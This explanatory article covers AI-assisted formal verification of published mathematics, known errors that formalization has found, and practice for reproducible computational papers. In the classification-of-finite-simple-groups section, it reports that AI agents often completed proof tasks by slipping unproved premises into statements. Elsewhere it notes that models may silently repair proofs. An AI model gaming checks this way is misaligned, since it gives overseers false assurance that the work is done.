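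Readers of a "Refuted Key Results" section should run `#print axioms` on the disproof. If it lists only the standard axioms, the formal statement is false. If it also lists a megatheorem assumed as an axiom, the formal statement and the megatheorem cannot both be true, and the reader still has to find out which one is false.

### What to do with a disproved statement

The steps below run roughly from least to most effort. The first four need only the paper and the Lean files, so it makes sense to finish them before contacting the authors.

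1. Reread the translation. Compare the formal statement with the printed one, including every definition and any non-standard axiom that the disproof uses. Check that the AI worked from the current version of the paper. Missed conditions and outdated versions are both known sources of false alarms, as miho, in *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, points out.
2. Look for conventions and unstated assumptions. A paper may say once, in its introduction, that all graphs are finite. Some assumptions are so common that nobody writes them down. For example, a mathematician who writes *x* · (1/*x*) = 1 means it for nonzero *x*, but in Lean 1/0 is 0 and the equation fails at *x* = 0. A counterexample that relies on 0, the empty set or some other degenerate case often points to a convention.
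3. Test the counterexample by hand. Write it in ordinary notation, and check that it satisfies every assumption in the paper and violates the conclusion. Then follow the printed proof with the counterexample in place of the general object. If the theorem is really false, some step of the proof has to fail, and finding that step is the best confirmation available.
4. Find out whether the main result depends on the claim. A false lemma may be unnecessary, or a weaker version may be enough. One way to test this is to replace the lemma with a corrected version in Lean and see whether the later proofs still compile.
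5. Ask the authors. Send them the counterexample in ordinary notation, say which version of the paper it applies to, and ask what they meant. They may already know about the problem. If they reply that an assumption was obvious, it should be one that the paper states somewhere or that other specialists would also take for granted.
6. Publish a correction that gives the false claim, the counterexample and whatever is still true. This is the hardest step to complete, because journals rarely publish corrections. Castillo-Ramirez would like to see a public record linked to each paper, where anyone could look up which mistakes people have reported and whether somebody has confirmed or fixed them.

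For the Bayesian learning paper, the first two steps would establish whether it assumes anywhere that the loss has a minimum. It might, for example, restrict the model's parameters to a closed and bounded set, on which every continuous loss has one. If it makes no such assumption, the counterexample is easy to confirm, and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−*x*)), a standard choice in machine learning, also has no minimum. The gap affects several theorems, but the AI added the missing condition and proved corrected versions. According to 新智元, DeepMind's notes describe it as a repairable flaw. One added sentence would probably fix the paper, and a correction would still be worthwhile because a reader might apply the printed theorems to a loss without a minimum.

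Three other records call for different checks:

| Paper | Objection in the record | Repair offered | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic theorems, *Journal of Modern Dynamics*, 2025 | Averages that should approach 1 have a real part that stays at 1/2 | For this problem, but not for several others | The averages, by hand |
| Computational complexity, ICALP 2026 conference | A proof rule that should add power already follows from the old rules | None | Whether the Lean version of the old rules is too permissive |
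| Quantum computing, 2026 | Four discrepancies in statements and initialization | Yes | Whether the algorithm and its complexity are unaffected, as the record says |

The complexity paper shows why rereading comes first. If the AI gave the old rules slightly more freedom than the paper does, the new rule would follow from them in Lean but not in the paper, and the objection to all three affected claims might disappear. In the ergodic theory case, miho reports that the disputed claim is also in the published version, which rules out an outdated preprint as the explanation.

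miho considers the validity of both papers to be in doubt, partly because the AI found no repair for some of the problems. That puts too much weight on the missing repairs. An AI that fails to repair a proof may simply have failed, just like one that fails to find a proof. The disproofs are the real evidence, and for these two papers a specialist could probably settle the central objection fairly quickly.

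Software can help with the rereading. According to 新智元, the HumanLean system from Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich uses AI to trace the theorems and assumptions that a formal proof relies on and to find differences between the code and the text.

### How many of the 1,109 are real errors?

Nobody knows yet how to tell an error in a paper from an error in its formalization. Of 27,939 papers, 1,109 (4.0%) have marked records. miho gives a total of 25,031 papers but about the same share. Another 75% or so have remarks about differences in wording and other minor objections, which are too common to be much help in judging any particular paper.

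Mistranslation alone could produce a figure like 4%. Suppose every paper is correct and has ten key results, and the AI mistranslates one result in 250 in a way that makes it false. The chance that a paper has at least one false formal statement is then 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or 3.9%. One in 250 would be a very low error rate for a translator, and experience with other formal statements suggests the real rate could well be higher. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关* (梦晨, 2026) mentions an audit that found 4,833 problems in five widely used Lean benchmarks, including counterexamples, vacuous theorems and unreliable axioms, all in code that had passed Lean's check.

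On the other hand, real errors in published theorems are not rare, and the AI reviewers presumably removed some of the mistranslations. The only way to find out is to audit a sample. If specialists examined 100 randomly chosen marks and confirmed 30 of them, the estimate for the whole collection would be

$$0.30 \times \frac{1{,}109}{27{,}939} \approx 1.2\%,$$

or about 333 papers with a confirmable error. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.9% to 1.6%.

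To be worth much, an audit would need several things:

- A random sample, drawn separately from mathematics and computer science. Noles reports marks on 2.1% of the mathematics papers and 5.9% of the computer science papers. Computer scientists may make more errors, or they may leave more assumptions unstated, and a combined sample could hide the difference.
- Two specialists in each paper's field who judge the record independently, and a third for disagreements.
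- A rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as an error. The Bayesian learning paper would count if the rule includes missing assumptions that are easy to add, and might not otherwise.
- The authors' replies, and a separate category for cases that nobody can settle. Counting unsettled cases as false alarms would make the papers look better than they are.
- A second sample, drawn from the papers without marks.

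The last item could change the result most. The other 26,830 papers are not free of errors. If the AI accidentally weakened a false theorem into a true one, it could have proved the weaker version and marked no error. If auditors found a false key result in 2 of 100 unmarked papers, that rate would imply about 537 such papers among all the unmarked ones, compared with 333 among the marked ones. The estimated share of all papers with a false key result would rise from 1.2% to 3.1%, and the AI would have marked fewer than two in five of them.

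### Checks that stop short of Lean

Somebody who only wants to find errors may not need Lean at all. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, keep the structure of a formal proof but write everything in ordinary language. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model divides the proof into small modules. Each one states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model also records which modules use which others, and which share assumptions such as "let *S* be a vector space". It can compare its version with the original and correct any differences.
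2. The model checks each module separately, taking for granted the earlier conclusions that the module uses.
3. The model looks at all the reported problems together and decides which ones matter, according to a standard of strictness that the user sets.
4. The whole process runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one proof for a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, a lemma established that a set *S* cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma used this as if all nonzero elements of *S* had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The method caught the mistake because the later lemma's module had to include an exact statement of what it used from the earlier one. Small modules also keep each check short, which matters because language models tend to do worse on long inputs.

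Barkallah and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that is now well behind the best. On 200 AI-written proofs for 80 competition problems, the method found around 90% of the wrong steps. Asking the same model directly to find them also caught around 90%, but raised more false alarms. The difference was larger on 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, where the method also found significantly more of the errors. On both sets, and on 16 research-level AI proofs with 24 errors identified by experts, the method found more errors than asking the model directly at any given precision (the share of reported errors that are real).

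Those results probably understate the precision on research papers. The benchmark includes only errors that the authors disclosed, so some apparent false alarms may be real errors that nobody has reported. The results may also overstate the share of errors found, if errors that authors eventually notice are easier to find than the rest.

Requiring every run to accept a proof also means rejecting more correct proofs. Suppose a single run catches a given error 60% of the time and wrongly rejects a correct proof 5% of the time. Eight independent runs would almost certainly catch the error, but they would also reject 34% of correct proofs. Real runs of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so adding runs would increase both rates by less than this. A user can choose more runs when missing an error would be serious, and fewer when nobody has time to investigate false alarms.

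Pseudo-formalization doesn't remove the translation problem, since the model can misread a proof or repair it without saying so while dividing it into modules. But a mathematician who doesn't know Lean can compare the modules with the original proof, and a module can cite a known theorem without anyone formalizing it. The drawback is that a language model makes the final judgment instead of Lean's kernel, so a pass doesn't guarantee that the proof is correct.

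Castillo-Ramirez's test used even less machinery. AI reported mistakes in five of a few dozen papers, and all five were real. Some were counterexamples to stated theorems. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A tool whose reports were right only 55% of the time would still get all five right about one time in twenty. Castillo-Ramirez also chose papers in familiar research areas, which made the reports easier to judge. Most people who come across a mark in Formal Papers won't know the paper's research area as well.

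The test also found a faulty proof in Castillo-Ramirez's own paper, though the theorem still seems to hold. If an AI repaired that proof, Formal Papers would probably not mark the result as refuted. At most, the mistake would appear among the remarks.

Castillo-Ramirez argues that formalizing every paper is slow and expensive, and that in most cases a certificate is unnecessary. Journals could instead offer an AI check at submission and have referees examine any concrete objections. After Formal Papers, the claim that writing the Lean code is slow looks dated. The slow part now is confirming that thousands of formal statements match the printed ones, and a reader with a specific counterexample can skip most of that work. If the counterexample is too complicated to check by hand, formalizing it and the one claim it contradicts is usually enough.

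## Errors that formalization has found in published work

People have not yet judged most of the 1,109 marks in Formal Papers. For a smaller number of errors, people have worked out what failed, what depended on it and whether a repair exists. They found most of these errors while trying to build a library or verify a theorem, not while looking for mistakes.

The consequences of these errors vary widely. Anyone who notices a slip, such as a wrong constant, can correct it immediately. A statement with a missing hypothesis is false as printed, but adding the hypothesis makes it true. A theorem that relies on a false lemma may still be true, but it needs a different proof. If the theorem itself is false, any results derived from it are also in doubt.

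| Published claim | Year | What formalization found | Main theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inequality by Terence Tao | 2023 | A bound that is infinite in one small case | True, with adjusted constants |
| Aumann's agreement theorem | 1976 | An assumption stated without proof | Not in doubt |
| Shchur's bound for the Morse lemma | 2013 | A gap in the proof | True |
| Roby's Lemma 8 on divided powers | 1976 | The lemma seems to be false | The theory survives |
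| A lemma on quasithin groups | 2004 | An equality that can fail | True |
| Walter's proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem | 1986 | A false step | True, by another route |
| Stability of the two Higgs doublet model | 2006 | The stated condition is not sufficient | False |

### Slips and missing assumptions

Tao found a typical slip in October 2023 while formalizing his own new paper in Lean. The proof used ½ log((*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1)), which is infinite when *n* = 3 and *k* = 2. The formal proof stalled at a step that required *n* − 3 to be positive, because the assumptions allowed *n* = 3. The original argument works for *n* ≥ 8, and cruder methods with a worse constant cover the smaller values.

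Few slips like this lead to a published correction, because authors fix them in the next version and readers correct them as they read. A dropped hypothesis is more dangerous, because somebody may apply the printed theorem in a case where it fails. The polynomial test behind MIP\* = RE had this defect, since its printed lower limit on one parameter was too small by a factor of 400.

The best-publicized case of 2026 may not have been an error. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are *common knowledge*, then those current probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

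The core of the proof averages the event's probability over *M*, the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge, in two ways. *M* divides into pieces within which the first person cannot tell the possibilities apart. That person gives the event probability *p* in every piece, so its probability in *M* is also *p*. *M* also divides into the second person's pieces, and the event has probability *q* in each of those, so its probability in *M* is also *q*. Therefore *p* = *q*.

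Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that Axiom Math, a startup that builds AI for formal proofs, flagged an assumption in the proof's foundations that Aumann stated but never proved. Scott Kominers, who has taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, asked colleagues about the assumption. They replied that it made sense and that Aumann surely knew it.

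A proof that relies on an unproved assumption is incomplete, but it is wrong only if the assumption is false, so "broken" is too strong a word here. Nothing in Fortune's description suggests that the assumption is false. Filling the gap is still worthwhile, because much of information economics builds on the theorem. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, also told Fortune about a saying in the Lean community that any proof that cannot be formalized is wrong. That is a poor rule for judging papers, since a formalization can fail for many reasons unrelated to the paper.

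### False lemmas under true theorems

Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem ran into a more serious problem in the theory of divided powers. Terms such as *x*²/2 are common in algebra, but number theorists often work in systems where one cannot divide by 2, or by some other prime. Divided powers are a substitute. They are operations γₙ that obey the rules that *xⁿ*/*n*! would obey if it existed, such as

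$$\gamma_2(x+y) = \gamma_2(x) + xy + \gamma_2(y).$$

Norbert Roby wrote some of the basic papers on the subject. Antoine Chambert-Loir of Université Paris Cité came across an error while translating this material for Lean, according to a *New Scientist* story that Wheeler quoted on a mailing list for Metamath, another proof assistant. Bernstein's *Proof errors*, a dated list of wrong proofs, locates the error in the proof of Roby's Lemma 8 and quotes Buzzard's comment that the lemma itself "seems to be false". Buzzard also alluded to errors in a 1978 appendix on the same topic by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus.

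The lemma was accepted for 48 years if Bernstein's date of 1976 is right, though *New Scientist* called the proof 60 years old. The repair was quick because specialists had used divided powers for decades and knew which results the theory had to produce. They only needed another way to prove them.

In an older example, Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in the proof of a 2013 theorem by Vladimir Shchur while formalizing it in the proof assistant Isabelle. The theorem is about hyperbolic spaces, where a path that is nearly as short as possible has to stay close to a shortest path, and it gives a bound on how close. *A corrected quantitative version of the Morse lemma* (2019), by Gouëzel and Shchur, closes the gap, and Isabelle has checked the corrected proof.

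### The classification of finite simple groups

The largest collection of such errors comes from the longest proof in mathematics, which concerns finite simple groups. A *group* is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo. A cube, for example, has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Performing two in a row gives another of the 24, and each can be undone by one of the 24. Finite groups break down into *simple* groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes.

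The classification of finite simple groups lists all of them. It has 18 infinite families: the cyclic groups whose size is a prime number, the alternating groups (the even permutations of five or more objects), and 16 families called groups of Lie type. Another 26 groups, called *sporadic*, belong to no family. The hard part is proving that no group is missing. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

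Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but the part about a class called quasithin groups was missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in 2004, in 1,221 pages. The Klein Project's *The Enormous Theorem* quotes Aschbacher as writing afterwards that the classification could be regarded as a theorem "(for the moment)". Another correction followed in 2008.

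机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) describes in detail how Axiom formalized the original proof in Lean. The company's mathematicians and engineers divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. The first AI agents began claiming tasks on October 2, 2026. An agent that needed a result nobody had proved yet could pass it to another agent as a new task.

Early on, agents often finished a task by adding an unproved premise to the statement, as FormalFlow's agents had, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on such premises. By October 10, the agents had proved that the Monster, the largest sporadic group, exists and is simple. Three days later, dozens of agents wrote code all day but completed only one milestone, because the remaining tasks were so big that no one could tell how much work was left. Axiom split those tasks into smaller ones and required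 the agents to explain how the pieces would fit together.

After 24 days the project had 43.1 million lines, more than three times as many as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. About 1.2 million of the project's lines came from an existing project, Qiuzhen-CFSG. According to *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026), Qiuzhen-CFSG had already reported complete proofs of the Feit–Thompson theorem and another major ingredient, the Bender–Suzuki theorem.

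Lean has verified that every finite simple group is the same, up to relabelling, as one of the groups constructed in Axiom's library. The proof contains no `sorry` and uses only the standard axioms. It does not establish that the library's list is the right one, and the repository describes its own review as a self-assessment. An outside reviewer would want to confirm above all that the list is not too broad, because the theorem would be trivial if the definition of one family accidentally admitted every group.

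Axiom Math's agents logged hundreds of anomalies in the published sources, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Axiom Math says that most were typographical errors, errors in tables or dropped hypotheses, and counts 34 "noteworthy deviations from the published record". Самойлова's *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики* (2026) reports that some of the 34 are statements with counterexamples. Bernstein says that Axiom gives counterexamples to more than 30 published claims, so nearly all of the 34 may be statements that are false as printed.

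One of the false statements is in Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups, the part that closed the gap from 1983. A lemma there, which had stood for 22 years, states that two quantities are equal. The agents found that for the group SL₂(5) one quantity is 1, but it would have to be 2 for the equation to hold. Replacing the equation with an inequality makes the lemma true, but a later argument relied on the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

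### The flaw in the Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most substantial deviation was in a 1986 proof by John Walter. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) gives the definitions needed to follow it. An *involution* is an element that gives the identity when applied twice, such as a half-turn. Its *centralizer* is the set of all elements that commute with it, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result. A subgroup is *normal* if no element of the larger group carries it to a different subgroup. *O*(*G*) denotes the largest normal subgroup of *G* that has an odd number of elements.

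Much of the classification consists of studying the centralizer *C*(*t*) of an involution *t* and inferring what the whole group *G* must be. This is more complicated when *C*(*t*) has an odd-sized normal subgroup that doesn't come from one in *G*. *G* is called *unbalanced* if *O*(*C*(*t*)) is not contained in *O*(*G*) for some involution *t*, where *O*(*H*) is the largest odd-sized normal subgroup of a group *H*. The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies the unbalanced groups.

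The alternating group A₇, the group of even permutations of seven objects, is an example. Let *t* swap objects 1 and 2 and also swap 3 and 4. Since *t* fixes only 5, 6 and 7, any permutation that commutes with *t* must permute those three among themselves. The identity and the two cyclic rotations of 5, 6 and 7 therefore form a three-element normal subgroup of the centralizer of *t*. But A₇ is simple and has an even number of elements, so *O*(A₇) contains only the identity, and A₇ is unbalanced.

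Walter's proof works with a certain family of simple groups and assumes that the family is closed under one operation. Start with a group in the family, choose an involution that acts on it, and take the simple group inside the centralizer. The result is supposed to be in the family again. Axiom's agents found that it sometimes isn't:

1. PSL₂(49) is in the family. It consists of the 2×2 matrices with determinant 1 whose entries come from the number system with 49 elements, where each matrix counts as equal to its negative.
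2. That number system contains the one with 7 elements, much as the complex numbers contain the real numbers. The operation that sends *x* to *x*⁷ is the counterpart of complex conjugation. Applying it twice gives *x* back, and the only elements it leaves unchanged are those of the smaller system.
3. Applying this operation to every entry of a matrix is therefore an involution that acts on PSL₂(49). It leaves the matrices with entries in the smaller system unchanged, and these form PSL₂(7), the simple group inside the centralizer.
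4. PSL₂(7) is not in the family. As 虎嗅网 explains, Walter's definition excludes it because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime that is one less than a power of 2.

At this point Walter's proof reaches PSL₂(7), a group that doesn't satisfy the proof's assumptions, so one step had no justification for 40 years. The group doesn't contradict the theorem, because it is well known and already on the list of simple groups.

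Mathematicians had already developed a "second-generation" proof of the classification that Axiom could have drawn on, so 虎嗅网 exaggerates when it writes that the whole 15,000-page original was in danger of collapse. Axiom didn't want to use the newer proof because it would have brought in many new prerequisites. Instead, the company consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two group theorists who had worked on the original classification. A theory that Solomon published in 1976 suggested a way around the faulty step.

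The agents followed this route and proved a new result, "Preservation of simple tops". Under suitable conditions, a certain simple group survives when one passes between particular subgroups. Together with known results, this yields the form of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs. Axiom published the argument in a 35-page paper. 机器之心 reports that after the formalization was finished, the company's mathematicians found a shorter route that uses the original methods and doesn't need the new result. Nobody had noticed the problem before, but it was easier to repair than it first looked.

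People can also find such errors without a proof assistant. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues keep a list of errata for the second-generation proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and thank at least 18 other mathematicians for finding errors. But those readers did not have to check every line, whereas a formalization has to prove everything it uses.

### A false theorem in particle physics

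*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes an error that, unlike those discussed so far, invalidated a main theorem. The Standard Model of particle physics has a single Higgs field. The two Higgs doublet model, a popular extension, has two, Φ₁ and Φ₂, each with two complex components. Its potential *V* gives the energy for every combination of field values. The potential is *stable* if there is a constant that *V* never falls below.

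In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a theorem that determines which potentials are stable, and their paper became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith wanted to add the theorem to PhysLib, a Lean library for physics, and expected the work to be routine. The paper was highly mathematical and seemed very likely to be correct, and no published work appeared to have questioned its main theorem.

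To see what went wrong, one can regroup the variables so that *V* depends on an overall size *K*₀ > 0 and a direction **k**, which is a vector of length at most 1:

$$V = K_0\,J_2(\mathbf{k}) + K_0^2\,J_4(\mathbf{k}).$$

Here *J*₂ comes from the quadratic terms of the potential and *J*₄ from the quartic terms. In a fixed direction where *J*₄ is positive and *J*₂ negative, *V* is a parabola in *K*₀ whose lowest value is −*J*₂²/(4*J*₄). Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that *V* is stable exactly when there is a number *c* ≥ 0 such that, in every direction,

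$$J_4 \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(J_2 < 0 \;\Rightarrow\; J_2^2 \le 4c\,J_4\right).$$

The same *c* has to work in all directions, but the condition in the 2006 paper applies to each direction separately. A potential can have a lower bound in every direction without having one overall.

For example, suppose each field has one real component, *a* for Φ₁ and *b* for Φ₂, and the potential is *V* = *b*⁴ − *ab*, which the model allows. Along any straight line from the origin, *V* has a minimum, which is −*a*²/(4*b*²) if *a* and *b* have the same sign and 0 otherwise. But as the line tilts towards the *a*-axis, *b* becomes small compared with *a* and the minimum decreases without limit. Setting *b* = 1 gives *V* = 1 − *a*, which also decreases without limit as *a* grows.

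Tooby-Smith gives another explicit potential that satisfies the 2006 condition but is not stable. This counterexample, which Lean has checked, refutes a theorem that had stood for 20 years. People wrote and checked the Lean code without extensive help from AI, which makes a mistranslation into Lean less likely.

The error probably did little damage, because many physicists look only at the quartic terms when they discuss stability, and the error does not affect the paper's conclusions about those terms. It may have gone unnoticed because people who cited the paper rarely needed the part that was wrong.

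Tooby-Smith calls this the first non-trivial error found in a physics paper through formalization. Because the paper was one of the first in physics that anyone tried to formalize, Tooby-Smith suggests that there could be many more such errors. The worry is reasonable, but a single case is very little evidence of how common they are. If five papers had been checked and only this one was faulty, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty papers would run from about 0.5% to 72%.

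### How often published mathematics is wrong

Better figures are scarce. Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, found only one earlier paper with relevant data. It counted published corrections, and its author conceded that mathematicians report few errors that way. Lamport instead used the *Mathematical Reviews* reviews written by the algebraist George Bergman, who, unlike most reviewers, read the papers carefully.

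Lamport counted a paper as wrong if it contained a serious incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that its author believed to be correct. The results were:

| | Papers | Share of all 84 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by Bergman | 84 | | |
| With a serious error | 28 | 33% | 24% to 44% |
| With an incorrect result | 11 | 13% | 7% to 22% |

The intervals account only for chance, as if the papers were a random sample, but all of them were in Bergman's own area, and most were presumably about ring theory. The papers were also not independent of each other. In the first 51 reviews, two of the eight papers with incorrect results were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors. The true share of papers with errors may be higher than a third, because even a careful reader misses some errors.

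The classification is also subjective, as Lamport admits. Lamport takes some comfort from having sorted the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and found 17 errors both times. But the totals match partly because one review was borderline the second time, and Lamport classed it as error-free to get the same total as before.

Axiom's project offers a rough comparison. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 139 source works in the plan given to the agents and 715 papers and books for the whole project. If each of the 34 noteworthy deviations came from a different work, 24% of the first group or 5% of the second would contain one. Several deviations may come from the same book, which would lower both figures. But some mistakes may also be missing from the list, because an agent can avoid a mistake by proving the next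 result in its own way.

### Are theorems true even when their proofs are wrong?

Many mathematicians believe that published theorems are nearly always true, even when their proofs are wrong. Ralph Boas's remark that proofs are wrong half the time is one version of this belief, and the formalizations seem to support it. The classification held despite more than 30 false claims in its sources, and comparing Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with the original papers revealed no mathematical errors in the passages that Asher investigated.

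People mostly choose famous theorems to formalize, so formalized papers are not a random sample of published work. A theorem that hundreds of mathematicians have used for decades has passed many informal tests, and if it were false, it would probably have led to a contradiction by now. Its survival is little evidence that a theorem from last year that nobody has used is correct.

The papers Bergman reviewed are closer to ordinary ones. Of the 28 with a serious error, 11 (39%) had an incorrect result. The 95% interval is 24% to 58%, with the same reservations as before. For the other 17, Bergman reported only that the proof was wrong, so those theorems may or may not be true. In this sample, "nearly always true" is too optimistic a description of theorems whose proofs have failed.

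Bernstein lists many theorems that did not survive:

- In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem about limits in abelian categories, an abstract setting for algebra. Many people used it until Amnon Neeman published a counterexample in 2002.
- In 1970 Baker implicitly answered a question about complex functions with yes. Julien Duval noticed a flaw in the argument, and in 2018 Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith proved that the answer is no. Other papers had reused the argument in the meantime.
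- In 2007 Semyon Alesker retracted a theorem from a 1999 paper in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, with the words "We do not know if Theorem A is true".

This evidence is biased in the opposite direction, because Bernstein collects failures, and false theorems are more memorable than those whose proofs needed an extra page. It does show that neither prestige nor decades of use guarantees that a result is correct. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal, turned to proof assistants after finding that a key lemma in an early work was wrong and could not be repaired. According to 虎嗅网, Voevodsky also accepted in 2013 that a result from 1989 was false, 15 years after someone else published a counterexample.

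Some of the disagreement is about whether to count only main theorems or supporting claims as well. The classification as a whole is true, but its sources contained false claims that were also published and that anyone could have cited. People who say that theorems are nearly always true usually mean main theorems, but a reader who wants to use Lemma 8 of a paper needs to know whether that lemma is true.

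The distinction between a false theorem and a missing hypothesis isn't sharp. In 2006 Roos proved that his 1961 theorem holds if the category has a set of generators, a condition that many of the categories in use satisfy. One could therefore describe the original error as a false theorem that stood for 41 years, or as a condition that Roos left out. Almost any false theorem becomes true under strong enough assumptions, so calling an error repairable means little unless the repaired theorem still covers the cases people care about.

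Unreported errors create the opposite bias. Authors tend to fix small errors silently, so a collection of reported errors makes wrong proofs look less repairable than they are. Tao posted a small error publicly, but most people would have just changed the constants. Axiom's count is unusual because it includes small errors. If "hundreds" of anomalies means at least 200, at most about one in six was noteworthy, and the main theorem held despite all of them.

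The belief that theorems are usually true is most reliable when there are other reasons to expect a theorem to hold, such as many worked examples or several independent proofs. It is unreliable in cryptography, where a proof is often the main reason to think a design is secure. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for OCB2, an encryption method that became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and presented practical attacks on OCB2, which showed that the security claim itself was false.

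## How to make a computational paper that others can rerun

Most empirical papers contain no theorem that Lean could check. The first check to run on them is usually computational reproduction, and how hard that is depends mostly on what the authors share. Miske and colleagues give a breakdown in their accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones:

| What the analysts had | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
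|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| The authors' data only | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Only the original sources of the data | 11.0% | 38.1% |

Authors who share code may be more careful in other ways, so missing code probably does not explain the whole gap. But an analyst without the code has to guess at every choice the paper leaves out.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Deposit the raw data, exactly as they arrived, in an archive that gives them a permanent identifier. Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, went back to 296 projects on a popular site for sharing research materials and could no longer find the files they wanted from 32 of them.
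2. Write a script for every step from the raw data to the results. Someone who deletes three odd rows in a spreadsheet leaves no record of it. Scripts should refer to files by their place in the project, as in `data/survey.csv`, because an address like `C:/Users/anna/survey.csv` exists on only one computer.
3. Pin the software environment, which means fixing the exact version of the programming language and of every package that the code uses.
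4. Fix the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers. Without it, an analysis that uses simulation or random sampling gives slightly different results each time.
5. Generate every number, table and figure in the paper from code, so that nobody has to copy results by hand.
6. Provide one command that runs everything in the right order.
7. Ask someone outside the project to run that command on another computer, with no help beyond the written instructions. This quickly exposes missing files and packages, which the authors don't notice because their own computers have them.

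Pinning the environment takes the most skill. The simplest tool is a lock file, a list of exact package versions. In R, a language for statistics, the package renv writes a lock file and can reinstall everything on it. A *container* bundles the code with the language, the packages and most of the operating system. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. Rebuilding a container from its recipe in five years may install newer software, so authors should deposit the finished container as well as the recipe. Functional package managers such as Nix and Guix instead build each program from an exact description of its source code and everything it depends on, so an old description still produces the old program as long as the source code is available. They are harder to learn than Docker.

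A ready-made environment saves the next person a lot of trouble. In an experiment with methods from computational social science, *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) reports success rates of 72.2% with uncurated repositories and 90% in a condition that used Binder, a free service that runs shared code in an online container. The difference in success rates could be due to chance, but the number of errors during the attempts fell from 65 to 8.

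The results a seed produces also depend on the environment. R changed its method for drawing random samples in version 3.6.0, so the same seed can select different people in earlier versions.

For a small project in R, the one command could run this script:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
set -e
Rscript -e 'renv::restore(prompt = FALSE)'
Rscript code/01_clean.R
Rscript code/02_model.R
Rscript -e 'rmarkdown::render("paper.Rmd")'
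```

The line `set -e` stops the run at the first error, so a later step cannot silently use an old file. The script then installs the recorded packages, cleans the data, fits the model and builds the paper.

The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* strongly encourages a master script like this one. It also requires a README file that gives the expected running time and shows which program produces which table or figure. The list of programs and their outputs is easy to neglect. For *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026), researchers reran the code behind papers from a leading conference. Sometimes the code produced raw output that appeared nowhere in the paper and had no script to interpret it, so they could not tell whether the result had reproduced.

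### Notebooks and executable papers

A *literate document* mixes prose with the code that produces the results. The most popular kind is the Jupyter notebook, which is made up of text cells and code cells, with each code cell's output below it. *Ten simple rules for writing and sharing computational analyses in Jupyter Notebooks* contrasts this format with the older habit of keeping code, results and documentation in separate files.

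Users can run a notebook's cells in any order, a weakness that ordinary scripts lack. Suppose one cell loads people's incomes and the next divides them by 1,000. If an author runs the second cell twice, the incomes are divided by a million, and the saved notebook will show results that nobody can get by running it from top to bottom. Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) found in *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* that changes to the same variable tend to be more scattered in scientific notebooks than in general ones, which makes such mistakes harder to spot. Authors can avoid this problem by restarting the notebook and running every cell in order before sharing it.

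In a paper with code attached, the text and the code are separate, and somebody has copied the numbers from one to the other. In an *executable paper*, the numbers in the text are themselves pieces of code. A sentence in R Markdown, a format for literate documents, might read:

```
Support was `r round(difference, 1)` points higher among people without a job.
```

When the author builds the paper, R replaces the code with the current value of `difference`. This rules out copying errors and outdated numbers. The surrounding words don't update, so if a change in the data made the difference negative, the sentence would still describe support as "higher".

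The journal eLife tried publishing articles with live code, interactive figures and computed values in the text (Tsang and Maciocci, *Welcome to a new ERA of reproducible publishing*). Readers could change a parameter and watch the figure change (Mulvany, 2021, *eLife Reproducible Articles*). After about six months of production, eLife had published six of these articles (Guizzardi, Bentley and Maciocci, *Announcing the next phase of Executable Research Articles*).

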